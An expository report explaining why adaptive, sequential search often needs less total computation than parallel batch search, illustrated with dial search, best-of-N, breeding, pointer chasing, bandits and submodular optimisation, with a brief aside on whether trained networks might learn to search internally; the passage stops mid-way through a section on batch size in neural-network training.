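# Why sequential search beats parallel search per unit of compute, and what follows for learned planners

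## What sequential and parallel search are, and how their cost is counted

In computer science, search means looking for a good option among many by trying some of them and scoring the results. A chess program searches among moves, and a drug-design program searches among molecules. A sequential search looks at each result before choosing the next try, while a parallel search chooses many tries at once and compares the results at the end. Both can find good options, but they often need very different amounts of computation, and sequential search frequently needs less. This difference also underlies an argument that training may lead some artificial neural networks to carry out searches internally.

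A search problem consists of a set of candidates and an *evaluator*, which is whatever scores a candidate (a suite of software tests, the result of a game, a formula). For example, a dial might turn smoothly from 0 to 100, with a meter that gives a reading at each setting. The settings are the candidates and the meter is the evaluator. As the dial turns up from 0, the reading rises to a single peak and then falls. Nobody knows where the peak is, and each reading takes a minute. The task is to narrow the peak's location to as short a range of settings as possible.

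*Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum* (Kiefer, 1953) shows how to do this with the best worst-case guarantee. One reading gives no hint of where the peak lies, but two do: if the meter shows more at 40 than at 60, the peak must lie to the left of 60. Someone with four readings starts at 40 and 60. If the reading at 40 is higher, the stretch from 0 to 60 remains. It already has a reading inside it, so one new reading at 20 completes the next pair. Whichever of those two is higher, a stretch 40 wide remains with a reading at its middle. A fourth reading right beside that one narrows the peak's location to a stretch barely more than 20 wide.

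With N readings, Kiefer's plan narrows the search to 1/U(N+1) of the dial, plus an arbitrarily small amount. Here U(N+1) is the (N+1)th Fibonacci number, from the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each later number is the sum of the two before it. Twenty readings leave 1/10,946 of the dial, less than a hundredth of a unit. If all twenty settings must be chosen beforehand, the best plan is ten evenly spaced close pairs, which leave 1/11 of the dial, or about nine units. Matching Kiefer's precision with such pairs takes 21,890 readings.

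### Work, serial depth and rounds

Blelloch and Maggs's *Parallel Algorithms* defines two of the measures this comparison needs. The *work* of a computation is the total number of operations in it, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. The name *serial depth* avoids confusion with other kinds of depth. Adding up sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions in any order. With a running total, every addition has to wait for the previous one, so the depth is fifteen. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, reduces the depth to four, while the work is still fifteen.

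Any measure of work needs a stated unit. For the dial, the unit is a reading. In other problems, it may be a position examined in a game, a word written by a language model, or an arithmetic operation. A comparison has a *matched budget* when both methods do the same amount of work, measured in the same unit.

A *round* is a batch of tries that the searcher chooses before seeing any of their results. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines rounds for a program that asks an outside source yes-or-no questions, where the questions in each round may depend only on answers from earlier rounds. The paper counts questions and rounds separately, because a program can use few questions but more rounds than it needs, or the reverse. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing* (Huseynzade, 2025) points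 out that some theorists leave the first batch out of the count. This report includes it, so a one-round search has no feedback.

Twenty readings of the dial can go into anything from one round to twenty:

| Rounds | Readings in each round | Share of the dial left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1/10,946 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/1,024 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/243 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/36 |
| 1 | 20 | 1/11 |

Every row takes the same amount of work. The top row is Kiefer's plan. The other plans place each round's readings in close pairs, spaced evenly over the remaining interval, so a round of k readings divides the interval's length by k/2 + 1. *Optimal Search for a Maximum with Sequences of Simultaneous Function Evaluations* covers the whole family, from Kiefer's plan to the single batch.

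A search that needs twenty rounds has a serial depth of at least twenty, because each round can start only after the previous one ends. But a search with a large serial depth may have few rounds. Suppose the meter were a computer simulation that ran through a thousand dependent steps to produce one reading. A search with a single round would then have a serial depth above a thousand, though none of those thousand steps would have helped to choose a setting.

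### Two meanings of "sequential"

In this report, "sequential search" has the meaning it has in the theory of search: the searcher uses the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. Theorists often call this "adaptive" search. The word "sequential" is used more loosely in ordinary speech, for any tries that come one after another in time.

Sequential search can reduce the total work only when an earlier result changes a later choice. Suppose someone chooses twenty evenly spaced dial settings in advance and tries them one at a time, taking a minute for each. After twenty minutes, they have done the same work and learned exactly as much as twenty people with twenty dials would have in one minute. Similarly, summing sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions whether they are added one after another or in a tree.

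A fixed list with a stopping rule is a weak form of sequential search. The searcher uses results, but only to decide whether to continue. Someone who stops at the first satisfactory result may well do less work than someone who tries everything on the list.

### Why the best sequential search never needs more work

Feedback can go unused, but having it cannot hurt. The proof consists of turning any parallel search into a sequential one:

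1. Take any parallel search, with any number of rounds and any number of tries in each.
2. Let a single processor make the tries of the first round one at a time, storing each result and acting on none of them until the round is complete.
3. The processor now holds exactly the information that the parallel search held at this point, so it can choose the same second round, and work through that in the same way.
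4. At the end it has made the same tries, seen the same results and reached the same answer. The work is equal.
5. This imitation is itself one of the searches open to a single processor. The best of them therefore needs at most as much work as the imitation, and so at most as much as the parallel search.

Huseynzade uses this argument to show that, for programs that read data in batches, reading each batch one item at a time never raises the number of reads. The same reasoning is standard for operations in general. If p processors finish a job in time T, one processor can do all their operations in time pT. A parallel time below 1/p of the best one-processor time would therefore be a contradiction, as *Distributed Algorithms and Optimization* (Zadeh and Santucci, 2017, lecture notes) points out. If the parallel search picks its tries at random, the single processor can make the same random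 choices.

There is no general way to convert a sequential search into a parallel one without extra work. To remove a round, a searcher must make in advance every query that the missing feedback might have led to, which is where the 21,890 readings come from. This extra work is the *search overhead* of the parallel method. Li and colleagues construct problems where it is very large and problems where it is zero. In one family of problems with E relevant yes-or-no facts, a single round has to ask about all E of them, while two rounds need only about log₂ E questions, or a few more than twenty for a million facts. In another family, the program needs E questions however many rounds it uses, because no answer makes any other question unnecessary. The same would be true of a dial whose reading at each setting had nothing to do with its neighbours. By the simulation argument, the overhead is never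 negative, but whether it is zero or a factor of a thousand depends on how much one result reveals about the rest.

Some parallel programs seem to beat the limit. In *Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Lai and Sahni studied a method that splits a problem into branches and discards those that cannot improve on the best solution so far. They showed that multiplying the number of processors could speed up the method by more than the same multiple, and that adding processors could also slow it down. Examining several branches at once changes the order in which the program finds good solutions, and finding one early lets it discard many branches. But one processor following the same order would discard just as many, so the extra processors beat a particular sequential program, which may not have been the best one.

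Other cases come from the hardware. San Diego State University's *Speedup* (1996), a set of lecture notes, reproduces a message from a programmer whose physics code took 556 seconds on one machine and 38 seconds on four, nearly fifteen times as fast on four times the equipment. Those who replied said the likely cause was that each machine's small, fast memory could hold a quarter of the problem but not all of it. Each useful operation therefore ran faster, though the number of them hardly changed.

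### What the comparison leaves out

Counting work ignores how long a search takes. Blelloch and Maggs argue that work is usually the most important measure of cost, because the price of a computer rises roughly with its number of processors and the price of using it rises with time. They allow exceptions, such as a weather forecast, which is useless if it arrives after the weather it predicts. With enough instruments, the one-round dial search finishes in a minute, while Kiefer's search takes twenty minutes on a single instrument. The one-round search does about 1,100 times the work to finish twenty times sooner, which may be worthwhile in an emergency. Intermediate plans often offer a better tradeoff. For example, two rounds of paired readings reach the same precision in two minutes with 416 readings.

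Serial depth limits how much extra processors can shorten the running time. Zadeh and Santucci give the standard bounds, which go back to a theorem of Brent's. If a computation takes time T₁ on one processor and T∞ on an unlimited number, then on p processors it takes at least T₁/p and, if properly scheduled, at most T₁/p + T∞. For Kiefer's search, T₁ is twenty minutes and T∞ is nineteen. A second instrument saves one minute, because the first two settings are fixed in advance and can be read at the same time. A third saves nothing, because each later reading can only be taken after the one before it.

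The price of a unit of work also varies. Modern AI runs mostly on graphics processors, which Zadeh and Santucci describe as having thousands of simple cores that must all perform the same operation at each step, each on different data. This suits a large batch of similar tries. A single sequence of tries, each dependent on the last, may leave most of the cores idle, but the owner still pays for them. Two methods that use the same number of arithmetic operations can therefore cost very different amounts of money, and the parallel one is usually cheaper. The difference shrinks when many people need searches done at once, because a chip can run a thousand separate sequential searches side by side. A count of tries also omits the work of deciding what to try next, which is trivial for the dial but can be considerable in other problems.

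*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on larger AI models commonly reports computation as a single number, which doesn't distinguish operations run in parallel from operations run in sequence. In its Sudoku example, many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total computation, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because a solver can fill in many of their squares independently.

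In work on language models, "sequential" usually means that the model writes one growing text, with each new attempt below the earlier ones, and "parallel" means that it writes several separate texts. The simulation argument does not cover this kind of sequential search. For example, *best-of-N* draws N independent answers and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. A sequential searcher can imitate this only if it generates each answer without seeing the earlier ones. In a single growing text, the earlier attempts and their mistakes stay in view and influence what follows. Writing one growing text is therefore a narrower class of method than sequential search, and the proof still holds when several short texts beat one long text of the same total length, as happens in some experiments on language models.

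### Networks that might search

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs score well. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and a language model produces a word or part of a word with each one. A *chain of thought* is text that the model writes before answering and can use as input to later forward passes. Liu and colleagues note that this gives the model more serial steps than its layers alone provide. A *learned planner* is a trained network that represents possible future actions or states internally and uses them to choose what to do. It is closely related to the "mesa-optimiser", which searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it.

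The amount of computation that search needs might affect what networks learn, because a network can do only a limited amount of arithmetic per decision. If using the results of earlier steps to guide later ones gives better decisions for the same arithmetic, then training that rewards good decisions may favour networks that search this way, provided that they can take enough dependent steps and that no shortcut scores as well with less arithmetic.

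## How much work feedback can save

On the dial, the best sequential search needed about a thousandth as much work as a single batch. In other problems, the amount of work that feedback saves depends partly on how quickly a search without feedback improves with more tries.

### Why best-of-N improves slowly

Suppose someone folds paper planes with the creases in random places and measures how far each one flies. The distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of one metre, so about two-thirds of the planes fly between 9 and 11 metres. In best-of-N, the person folds N planes, tests them all and keeps the one that flies farthest.

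On average, the best of 10 planes flies 1.5 metres further than a typical one, the best of 100 flies 2.5 metres further, and the best of 1,000 flies 3.2 metres further. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a comparison of methods for computing such figures, gives 6.4 standard deviations for ten billion draws, which is 6.4 metres here. Doubling the gain from 3.2 metres to 6.4 therefore takes ten million times as many planes.

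A short proof shows that this slowdown also occurs with distributions other than the bell curve. Let X₁ to X_N be the candidates' scores, M the highest of them, and t any positive number. E[…] is the average over many repetitions.

1. e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)]. The curve of the exponential function bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. This is Jensen's inequality.
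2. e^(tM) is the largest of the N numbers e^(tX₁) to e^(tX_N). All of them are positive, so the largest is at most their sum.
3. If every candidate comes from the same distribution, the average of that sum is N·E[e^(tX)], where X is a single draw.
4. So e^(t·E[M]) is at most N·E[e^(tX)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N + ln E[e^(tX)]) / t.

E[e^(tX)] is called the *moment-generating function* of the distribution. If it is finite for some positive t, we can hold that t fixed as N grows, so only ln N changes in the bound. Each doubling of N therefore raises the bound by the same amount, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million. The proof doesn't require the planes' distances to be independent. The same bound holds if the folder coordinates the batch, for example to avoid near-duplicates, as long as each plane's distance has the same distribution as before.

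For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the moment-generating function is e^(σ²t²/2). The bound becomes (ln N)/t + σ²t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ. Substituting that value gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives this calculation and adds a lower bound of σ√(ln N)/√(π ln 2) for independent draws. The best score therefore grows as √(ln N), up to a constant factor. For 1,000 planes, the upper bound is 3.7 metres and the true value is 3.2 metres.

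### When a few candidates are far better than the rest

The proof breaks down if the moment-generating function is infinite for every positive t. This happens in *heavy-tailed* distributions, where the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than exponentially. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the tail with a number θ. The chance of a score above x shrinks roughly as e^(−x^θ), and the expected best score among N candidates grows as (ln N)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles ln N, which multiplies the expected best score by about 1.4 if θ is 2, as for the normal distribution, by 2 if θ is 1, and by 4 if θ is 1/2. Only the last case is heavy-tailed, and even there the returns diminish as N grows.

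Power laws have even heavier tails. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a score above x is (s/x)^α, where s is the lowest possible score. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the typical best score among K such candidates. All K score below x with probability (1 − (s/x)^α)^K, and setting this to one half gives a median best score of about s·(K/ln 2)^(1/α). If α is 3, a thousand times as many candidates raise the median best score tenfold. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the average best score grows at the same rate.

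A large batch can work well for candidates like these, as long as the evaluator can identify the outstanding ones. A faulty tape measure that occasionally reads 200 metres would also produce heavy-tailed scores, and best-of-N would select its errors. Zhang and colleagues analyse this problem for language models, where a second, fallible model often scores the answers.

### Starting each round from the last winner

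The folder could instead divide the 1,000 planes into ten rounds of 100. After the first round, every plane is a copy of the previous round's winner with some creases moved at random. Suppose the copies fly as far as that winner on average, again with a standard deviation of one metre. Each round then gains about 2.5 metres, and ten rounds gain about 25. By the bound above, a single batch would need more than 10¹³⁵ planes to match that gain on average.

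Multiplying the expected gain of a round by the number of rounds gives the return to other ways of dividing the same work:

| Rounds | Planes in each round | Expected gain in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 154 |
| 500 | 2 | 282 |

No paper plane will fly 292 metres. The calculation assumes that each winner passes its whole advantage to its copies, so that gains add up, and that copies of an excellent plane vary as much as copies of a poor one. Neither assumption is quite true of real planes, but ten rounds would keep their advantage even if both were far from true.

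Part of a winner's distance is luck, such as a helpful draught, which its copies do not inherit. Breeders have the same difficulty with animals that grew large because they ate well. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) gives their standard prediction, the *breeder's equation*, which says that the response to selection equals h² times the selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation that comes from genetic effects parents pass on, and Hill puts it at about 25% for the body weight of chickens. If h² were also 25% for planes, ten rounds would gain only 6.3 metres. But luck would also account for most of the 3.2 metres gained by the winner of a single batch, leaving a true advantage of 0.8 metres, so the ratio between the two methods would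 still be nearly eight.

Random changes to a good design also tend to make it worse. If copies fly a metre less on average than the plane they came from, ten rounds gain 16 metres instead of 25. The single batch would do better only if the drop exceeded 2.4 metres a round.

Shrinking variation limits the total gain. If the spread of distances halves each round, the gains are 2.5 metres, 1.25, 0.63 and so on, which total at most about 5 metres. If the spread shrinks by a tenth each round, ten rounds gain 16 metres. Ten rounds gain less than one batch only if each round leaves less than about 23% of the previous spread.

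Heavy tails also reduce the value of feedback. When the gain from the best of N candidates grows as N^(1/α), dividing the work into r rounds multiplies the total gain by r^(1−1/α). For ten rounds and an α of 3, that is a factor of 4.6. As the tail gets heavier and α falls towards 1, the advantage disappears, because a single lucky candidate contributes most of the total however many rounds there are.

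### Evidence from breeding

An Illinois experiment that has bred maize for high and for low oil content since 1896 tests whether variation lasts under repeated selection. Hill reports that the high-oil lines were still responding after 100 generations, while the low-oil lines had stopped at almost no oil. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, oil content rose quickly when the experimenters reversed selection in the low lines at generation 48, so those lines had reached a physical limit with plenty of variation left.

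The gains can also be fairly steady. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* describes ducks that had gained 2.77 genetic standard deviations by the eighth generation and 4.07 by the twelfth, averages of 0.40 and 0.37 per generation. Hill cites a trial that shows the cumulative change in chickens. At eight weeks, birds from a 2001 commercial population weighed 3.95 kilograms, and birds from a 1957 population raised on the same diet weighed 0.81 kilograms.

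Variation lasts this long because many genes each have a small effect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the maize genome contributed to the difference in oil content, none accounting for more than 2% of it. If only a few genes had been involved, selection would soon have made the best version of each universal, leaving no variation to select from. New mutations also add variation. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* cites them as the best explanation for 130 generations of steady increase in the weight of flour beetle pupae.

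These populations had many parents in each generation, unlike the paper planes, which all descend from one winner. In a standard model that Hill describes, the initial variation can supply a total gain of about 2Nₑ times the gain in an early generation, where Nₑ, the *effective population size*, is roughly the number of individuals that breed. A population with 50 effective parents could gain about 100 times as much in total as in an early generation, but one with a single self-fertilising parent could gain only about twice as much. A search that keeps only the best candidate gains most in the next round, but it then depends on fresh changes, such as the planes' random creases, to supply variation.

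Breeders save work in a different way, through *multi-stage selection*. *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* explains that plant breeders first test many individuals roughly, then test fewer of them more precisely at each later stage. They use the early results to choose which candidates to keep testing, so they don't waste effort on poor ones. The final winner is still one of the original N, so the best-of-N bound limits its quality. To get past that bound, breeders have to cross the winners and select again among their offspring.

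Each such cycle takes time, so *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* compares programmes by the gain per cycle divided by the cycle's length in years. A programme with less accurate selection can gain more per year if its cycles are short enough.

### The weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated repeated selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The goal is to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from random typing on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Typing whole strings at random would take about that many tries on average.

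Dawkins's program starts from a random string, makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and repeats. In one run Dawkins published, it reached the target in 43 generations. At 100 copies per generation, that would be 4,300 tries.

In a simpler version, the program changes one randomly chosen character to a different random character at each step, and keeps the change if the score rises. When j characters are wrong, the chance of picking one of them is j/28, and the chance of replacing it with the right character is 1/26, so an improvement takes 728/j tries on average. If all 28 characters start out wrong, fixing them takes about 2,860 tries on average, with about a quarter of those needed for the last character.

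These savings depend on an evaluator that gives partial credit by counting the correct characters. If it reported only whether the entire line was right, like a combination lock, each failure would rule out just one string. A searcher who never repeated a string would still need about half of 10⁴⁰ tries on average. Dawkins acknowledged that the example was misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target to compare organisms with. In most practical searches, nobody knows the answer in advance either, so partial credit must come from something measurable, such as the distance a plane flies.

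The weasel program is nevertheless a poor demonstration that a search needs many rounds. Someone could test a line of 28 As together with all 728 lines that differ from it in one character. If a change raises the score, the new character is correct, and if every change at a position lowers the score, the A was already correct. This single batch of 729 tries identifies the whole target line, with less work than the random program needs. Partial credit accounts for nearly all of the reduction from 10⁴⁰ tries, because the right character in one position does not depend on the characters in the others.

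### The exact price of a round

In *pointer chasing*, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. Suppose there are ten filing cabinets, each with 1,000 drawers numbered from 0 to 999, and every drawer contains a number. The searcher opens drawer 0 of the first cabinet, then uses the number inside to choose which drawer to open in the next cabinet, and so on. The task is to find out whether the drawer opened in the last cabinet contains a zero.

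Huseynzade's theorem gives the exact cost of doing this in a limited number of rounds. With k cabinets of m drawers each and d rounds, where d is between 1 and k, the searcher must open

(k − d)m + d

drawers in the worst case. Ten rounds need 10 drawers, nine need 1,009, five need 5,005 and one needs 9,001. Each round removed costs another 999 drawers.

To achieve this with five rounds, the searcher follows the trail through the first four cabinets, opening one drawer per round. In the fifth round, the searcher opens the next drawer on the trail and every drawer in the last five cabinets. The searcher can then follow the rest of the trail without opening any more drawers. A searcher with only one round opens the first drawer and all 9,000 drawers in the other nine cabinets.

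To prove that no strategy does better, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who decides what each drawer contains only when the searcher opens it. The opponent usually puts a drawer's own number inside it, so drawer 7 contains a 7. If every drawer in a cabinet holds its own number, a searcher who opens them all learns only that the trail leaves the cabinet with the same number it entered with, not what that number is.

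The opponent makes an exception for the first unopened drawer on the trail. When the searcher opens it, the opponent fills it so that the trail leads to an unopened drawer in the next cabinet that has one. Drawers the searcher is opening in the same round count as opened. The trail can pass through a cabinet in between only if the searcher has opened all 1,000 of its drawers.

The searcher can therefore get past at most one cabinet per round by opening a single drawer. Over d rounds, it can do this for at most d cabinets, and it must open all m drawers in each of the others. If it stops early, a drawer on the trail remains unopened, and the opponent can fill that drawer with whichever number makes the searcher's answer wrong.

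If the opponent put a zero in every drawer off the trail, a searcher with two cabinets and one round could open only the second cabinet, find 1,000 zeros and know the answer without knowing where the trail came in. That is one drawer fewer than the true minimum of 1,001. Huseynzade developed the proof with the language model Claude, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the theorem. It applies to searchers who do not choose at random, and Huseynzade does not settle how many drawers randomised searchers must open.

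Searching in fewer rounds requires so few extra drawers only because all possible trails share the same ten cabinets. If every drawer led to a separate cabinet, a ten-round search would still open only ten drawers, but a one-round search would have to open about 10²⁷ to cover every possible trail.

### What the saving depends on

Feedback saves work when results carry information about where to look next and steps build on one another. A wrong guess at the combination lock gives no hint about where to look next. The weasel's characters can each be found separately, so those steps don't build on one another. Pointer chasing meets both conditions. So does the plane folder's search, because the second round's designs don't exist until the first round has a winner.

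Huseynzade gives a general limit on the extra questions needed to merge two rounds into one. Suppose the first round has q questions, each with v possible answers, and q′ of the questions in the next round depend on those answers. Asking everything at once then takes at most (v^q − 1)·q′ extra questions. For the filing cabinets, v is 1,000 and both q and q′ are 1, which gives the 999 extra drawers.

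A single yes-or-no answer saves little under this formula, because asking both possible follow-up questions takes only one more question than asking the right one. But the savings compound over a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next question. If the chain is twenty yes-or-no questions long and no two sequences of answers lead to the same question, a single batch has to contain 1,048,575 questions to cover every possible path.

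## How many rounds of feedback a problem needs

Suppose a searcher has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 by asking questions of the form "Is it larger than x?" If each question can depend on the earlier answers, the searcher can halve the range each time and finish in 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A searcher who must write down every question in advance needs 999,999, because only "Is it larger than 500?" can distinguish 500 from 501, and every other pair of neighbours likewise needs its own question.

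A second round makes nearly all of these questions unnecessary. The searcher first asks 999 questions that cut the range into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 numbers, then another 999 to find the number within its block, for a total of 1,998. Three rounds take 297 questions, five take 75 and ten take 30.

If the searcher may ask any yes-or-no question, feedback doesn't help. Every number up to a million can be written with 20 binary digits, so the searcher can ask in a single batch whether each digit is a 1. No strategy with feedback needs fewer questions, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 numbers. The hidden number is the same in both games, so how much a round of feedback helps depends on the questions allowed as well as on what is hidden.

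Feedback is also nearly useless for finding a ring in one of a million identical boxes. Like a wrong guess at the combination lock, an empty box rules out only itself, so feedback helps only by letting the searcher stop early. Opening the boxes one by one until the ring turns up takes about 500,000 boxes on average, while a single batch must include 999,999 to be sure of locating it. With a budget of 1,000 boxes, the chance of finding the ring is one in a thousand however many rounds there are. Opening p boxes per round makes the search p times as fast, which is the largest speedup that p tries per round can give. A quantum computer would gain only about √p on the same search, as Carolan, Gilani and Vempati report in *Quantum advantage and lower bounds in parallel query complexity* (2024).

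### Finding the best slot machine

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a searcher learns about several options by trying them, and each try gives a noisy result. Suppose a casino has 65,536 slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and the searcher wants to find the one with the highest chance. The difficulty depends on the gap Δ between the two highest chances.

After m pulls of each machine, the probability that a particular worse machine looks better than the best one is at most about e^(−cmΔ²), where c is a constant. With only one round, the searcher must pull each machine enough times that none of the other 65,535 is likely to come out ahead by luck. This requires m to be proportional to (log n)/Δ², where n is the number of machines.

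With feedback, the searcher can begin with only about 1/Δ² pulls per machine. Some poor machines will look good by luck, but most will not, and the searcher can discard those. If a sixteenth of the machines remain, the same total number of pulls gives each one sixteen times as many. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of pulls per machine, so the next round can discard a much larger share of the remaining machines.

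Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, worked out the price of each round. To find the k best of n machines in r rounds, their method needs a number of pulls proportional to

(n/Δ²) · (log⁽ʳ⁾ n + log k),

where log⁽ʳ⁾ n means taking the logarithm r times, stopping if it reaches 1. For 65,536 machines and logarithms to base 2, this term is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three and 1 with four. Going without feedback therefore multiplies the work by something like 16, compared with 50,000 in the game of "Is it larger than x?".

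The function log* n counts how many times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1. It is 4 for 65,536 and only 5 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that log* n rounds, up to a constant factor, are necessary and sufficient to achieve the lowest worst-case number of pulls. They conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic problem. Earlier methods that discarded half of the machines each round took about log n rounds, or 16 in this casino, but the new method requires a lower limit on Δ in advance.

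### Choosing a set with diminishing returns

A city plans to open libraries at k of n possible sites and wants as many residents as possible to live within walking distance of one. A new library reaches fewer new residents when the city already has many libraries, because some of the people near it already have one nearby. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns *submodular*. In this problem, a query calculates how many residents a given set of sites would serve.

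The usual *greedy* method adds whichever site serves the most new residents, then repeats this k times. It always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the best k sites would serve V residents. However many the city serves so far, opening all k of those sites would close the remaining gap to V.
2. By diminishing returns, at least one of the k sites would close 1/k of the gap on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well.
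3. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · V, which is less than V/e.

No method can guarantee a better share than the greedy method for every submodular function unless it makes more queries than any fixed power of n. But the greedy method needs k rounds, because each choice depends on the sites already chosen.

*An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) reduces the number of rounds to one proportional to log n, while getting arbitrarily close to 63% of the optimum. Squaring the number of candidate sites therefore only doubles the number of rounds. The method adds sites in large blocks. Before adding a block, it draws random blocks from the remaining candidates, measures how much each site contributes to them, and discards the sites that contribute little. It repeats this until a random block is good enough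 to add. The paper also cites a proof that no method can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum in substantially fewer than log n rounds.

Gaining the last bit of quality takes many more rounds. Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020) prove in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* that any method with r rounds must, in the worst case, fall short of 1 − 1/e by at least an amount proportional to the smaller of 1/r and (log n)²/r³. At first, halving the shortfall therefore takes at least twice as many rounds, and coming extremely close takes a number of rounds that grows as a power of n. Their proof uses a problem in which layers of candidates hide the good choices. Until the searcher has identified one layer, it cannot distinguish the next layer from those beyond it, so each round reveals only one layer.

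This result depends on the limit of k libraries. If the city can open any number, but extra libraries can lower the total value (because they cost money, for example), the best that any practical method can guarantee is half of the optimum. Li, Liu and Vondrák show that either a random set of sites comes close to half, or a method can get more than half in a fixed number of rounds that doesn't grow with n. So in the cases that are hardest to improve with many rounds, one round is enough to come close to half.

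### When extra queries do not replace rounds

Suppose the searcher has n dials instead of one and wants the settings that give the lowest reading. The readings form a bowl that may have sharp creases, and mathematicians call this problem *non-smooth convex minimisation*. A searcher who measures the height and slope at one point, moves downhill and repeats can guarantee an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

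Balkanski and Singer (2018) prove in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that taking n² or even n¹⁰ readings per round does not improve the worst-case rate, as long as the number of rounds is below roughly the cube root of n. Extra readings do not help even for bowls that curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, where the error shrinks as 1/r.

Their proof builds a bowl from a hidden list of n plus and minus signs, one for each dial, divided into r + 1 blocks. Each block's score measures how closely the dial settings match its signs, minus a handicap that is larger for later blocks. The reading is the highest of these scores, so the searcher must bring all of them down. If the searcher doesn't know a block's signs, matches and mismatches nearly cancel, leaving a score close to zero before the handicap. The earliest unknown block has the smallest handicap,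 so its score keeps the later blocks from affecting the reading. The searcher can therefore learn only one block per round, however many readings each round includes, much as in pointer chasing. After r rounds, the last block is still unknown, so the searcher's final settings for that block are poor.

Balkanski and Singer credit Arkadi Nemirovski with a similar construction from 1994, which they had not known about. They also note two exceptions. With few variables, it can be practical to take enough readings to cover the whole range. And if the function is a sum of many separate parts, the searcher can measure their slopes at the same time. The second exception includes training neural networks.

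### Problems that seem to need many steps

In the problems so far, the searcher lacks information that only queries can provide. Other problems supply all the information at the start, with no outside evaluator to consult, but still seem to need a long chain of calculations. One is Rule 110, a system of black and white cells in a row. Eight rules determine a cell's colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The first row determines every later row, but the obvious way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to work out the preceding rows in order, which gives a large serial depth.

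Liu and colleagues call such a problem *inherently serial*. They define a yes-or-no problem as *parallel* if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and a longest chain of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. They call the class of parallel problems TC, and the problems outside it are inherently serial. TC lies inside P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

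Some problems in P are *P-complete*, meaning that a fast parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into them. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a logic circuit's output from its wiring diagram and inputs. Predicting Rule 110 is another. Colliding billiard balls can carry out the logic of any computer, so predicting them in general must be just as hard.

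Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists, meaning that TC is strictly smaller than P. Liu and colleagues assume this, and without the assumption they could not call any of these problems inherently serial. The lower bounds on rounds for slot machines, libraries and creased bowls don't depend on it, because in those problems the missing information has to come from outside the searcher.

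Doing more work can reduce depth in these problems too. A computer can guess an entire history and check all its steps at once, since checking a step only requires looking at the one before. But the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the history. If each of 50 steps had two equally likely outcomes, finding the right history would take about 10¹⁵ guesses on average.

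The classification describes a problem's hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For problems harder than those in P, the total amount of computation is usually a bigger obstacle than its depth.

### Rounds in the training of neural networks

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out which small change to the network's numbers would most reduce its error on them (the *loss*), and makes that change. The network changes only after the whole batch, so each batch is one round of feedback.

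McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a formula for the tradeoff between rounds and work:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

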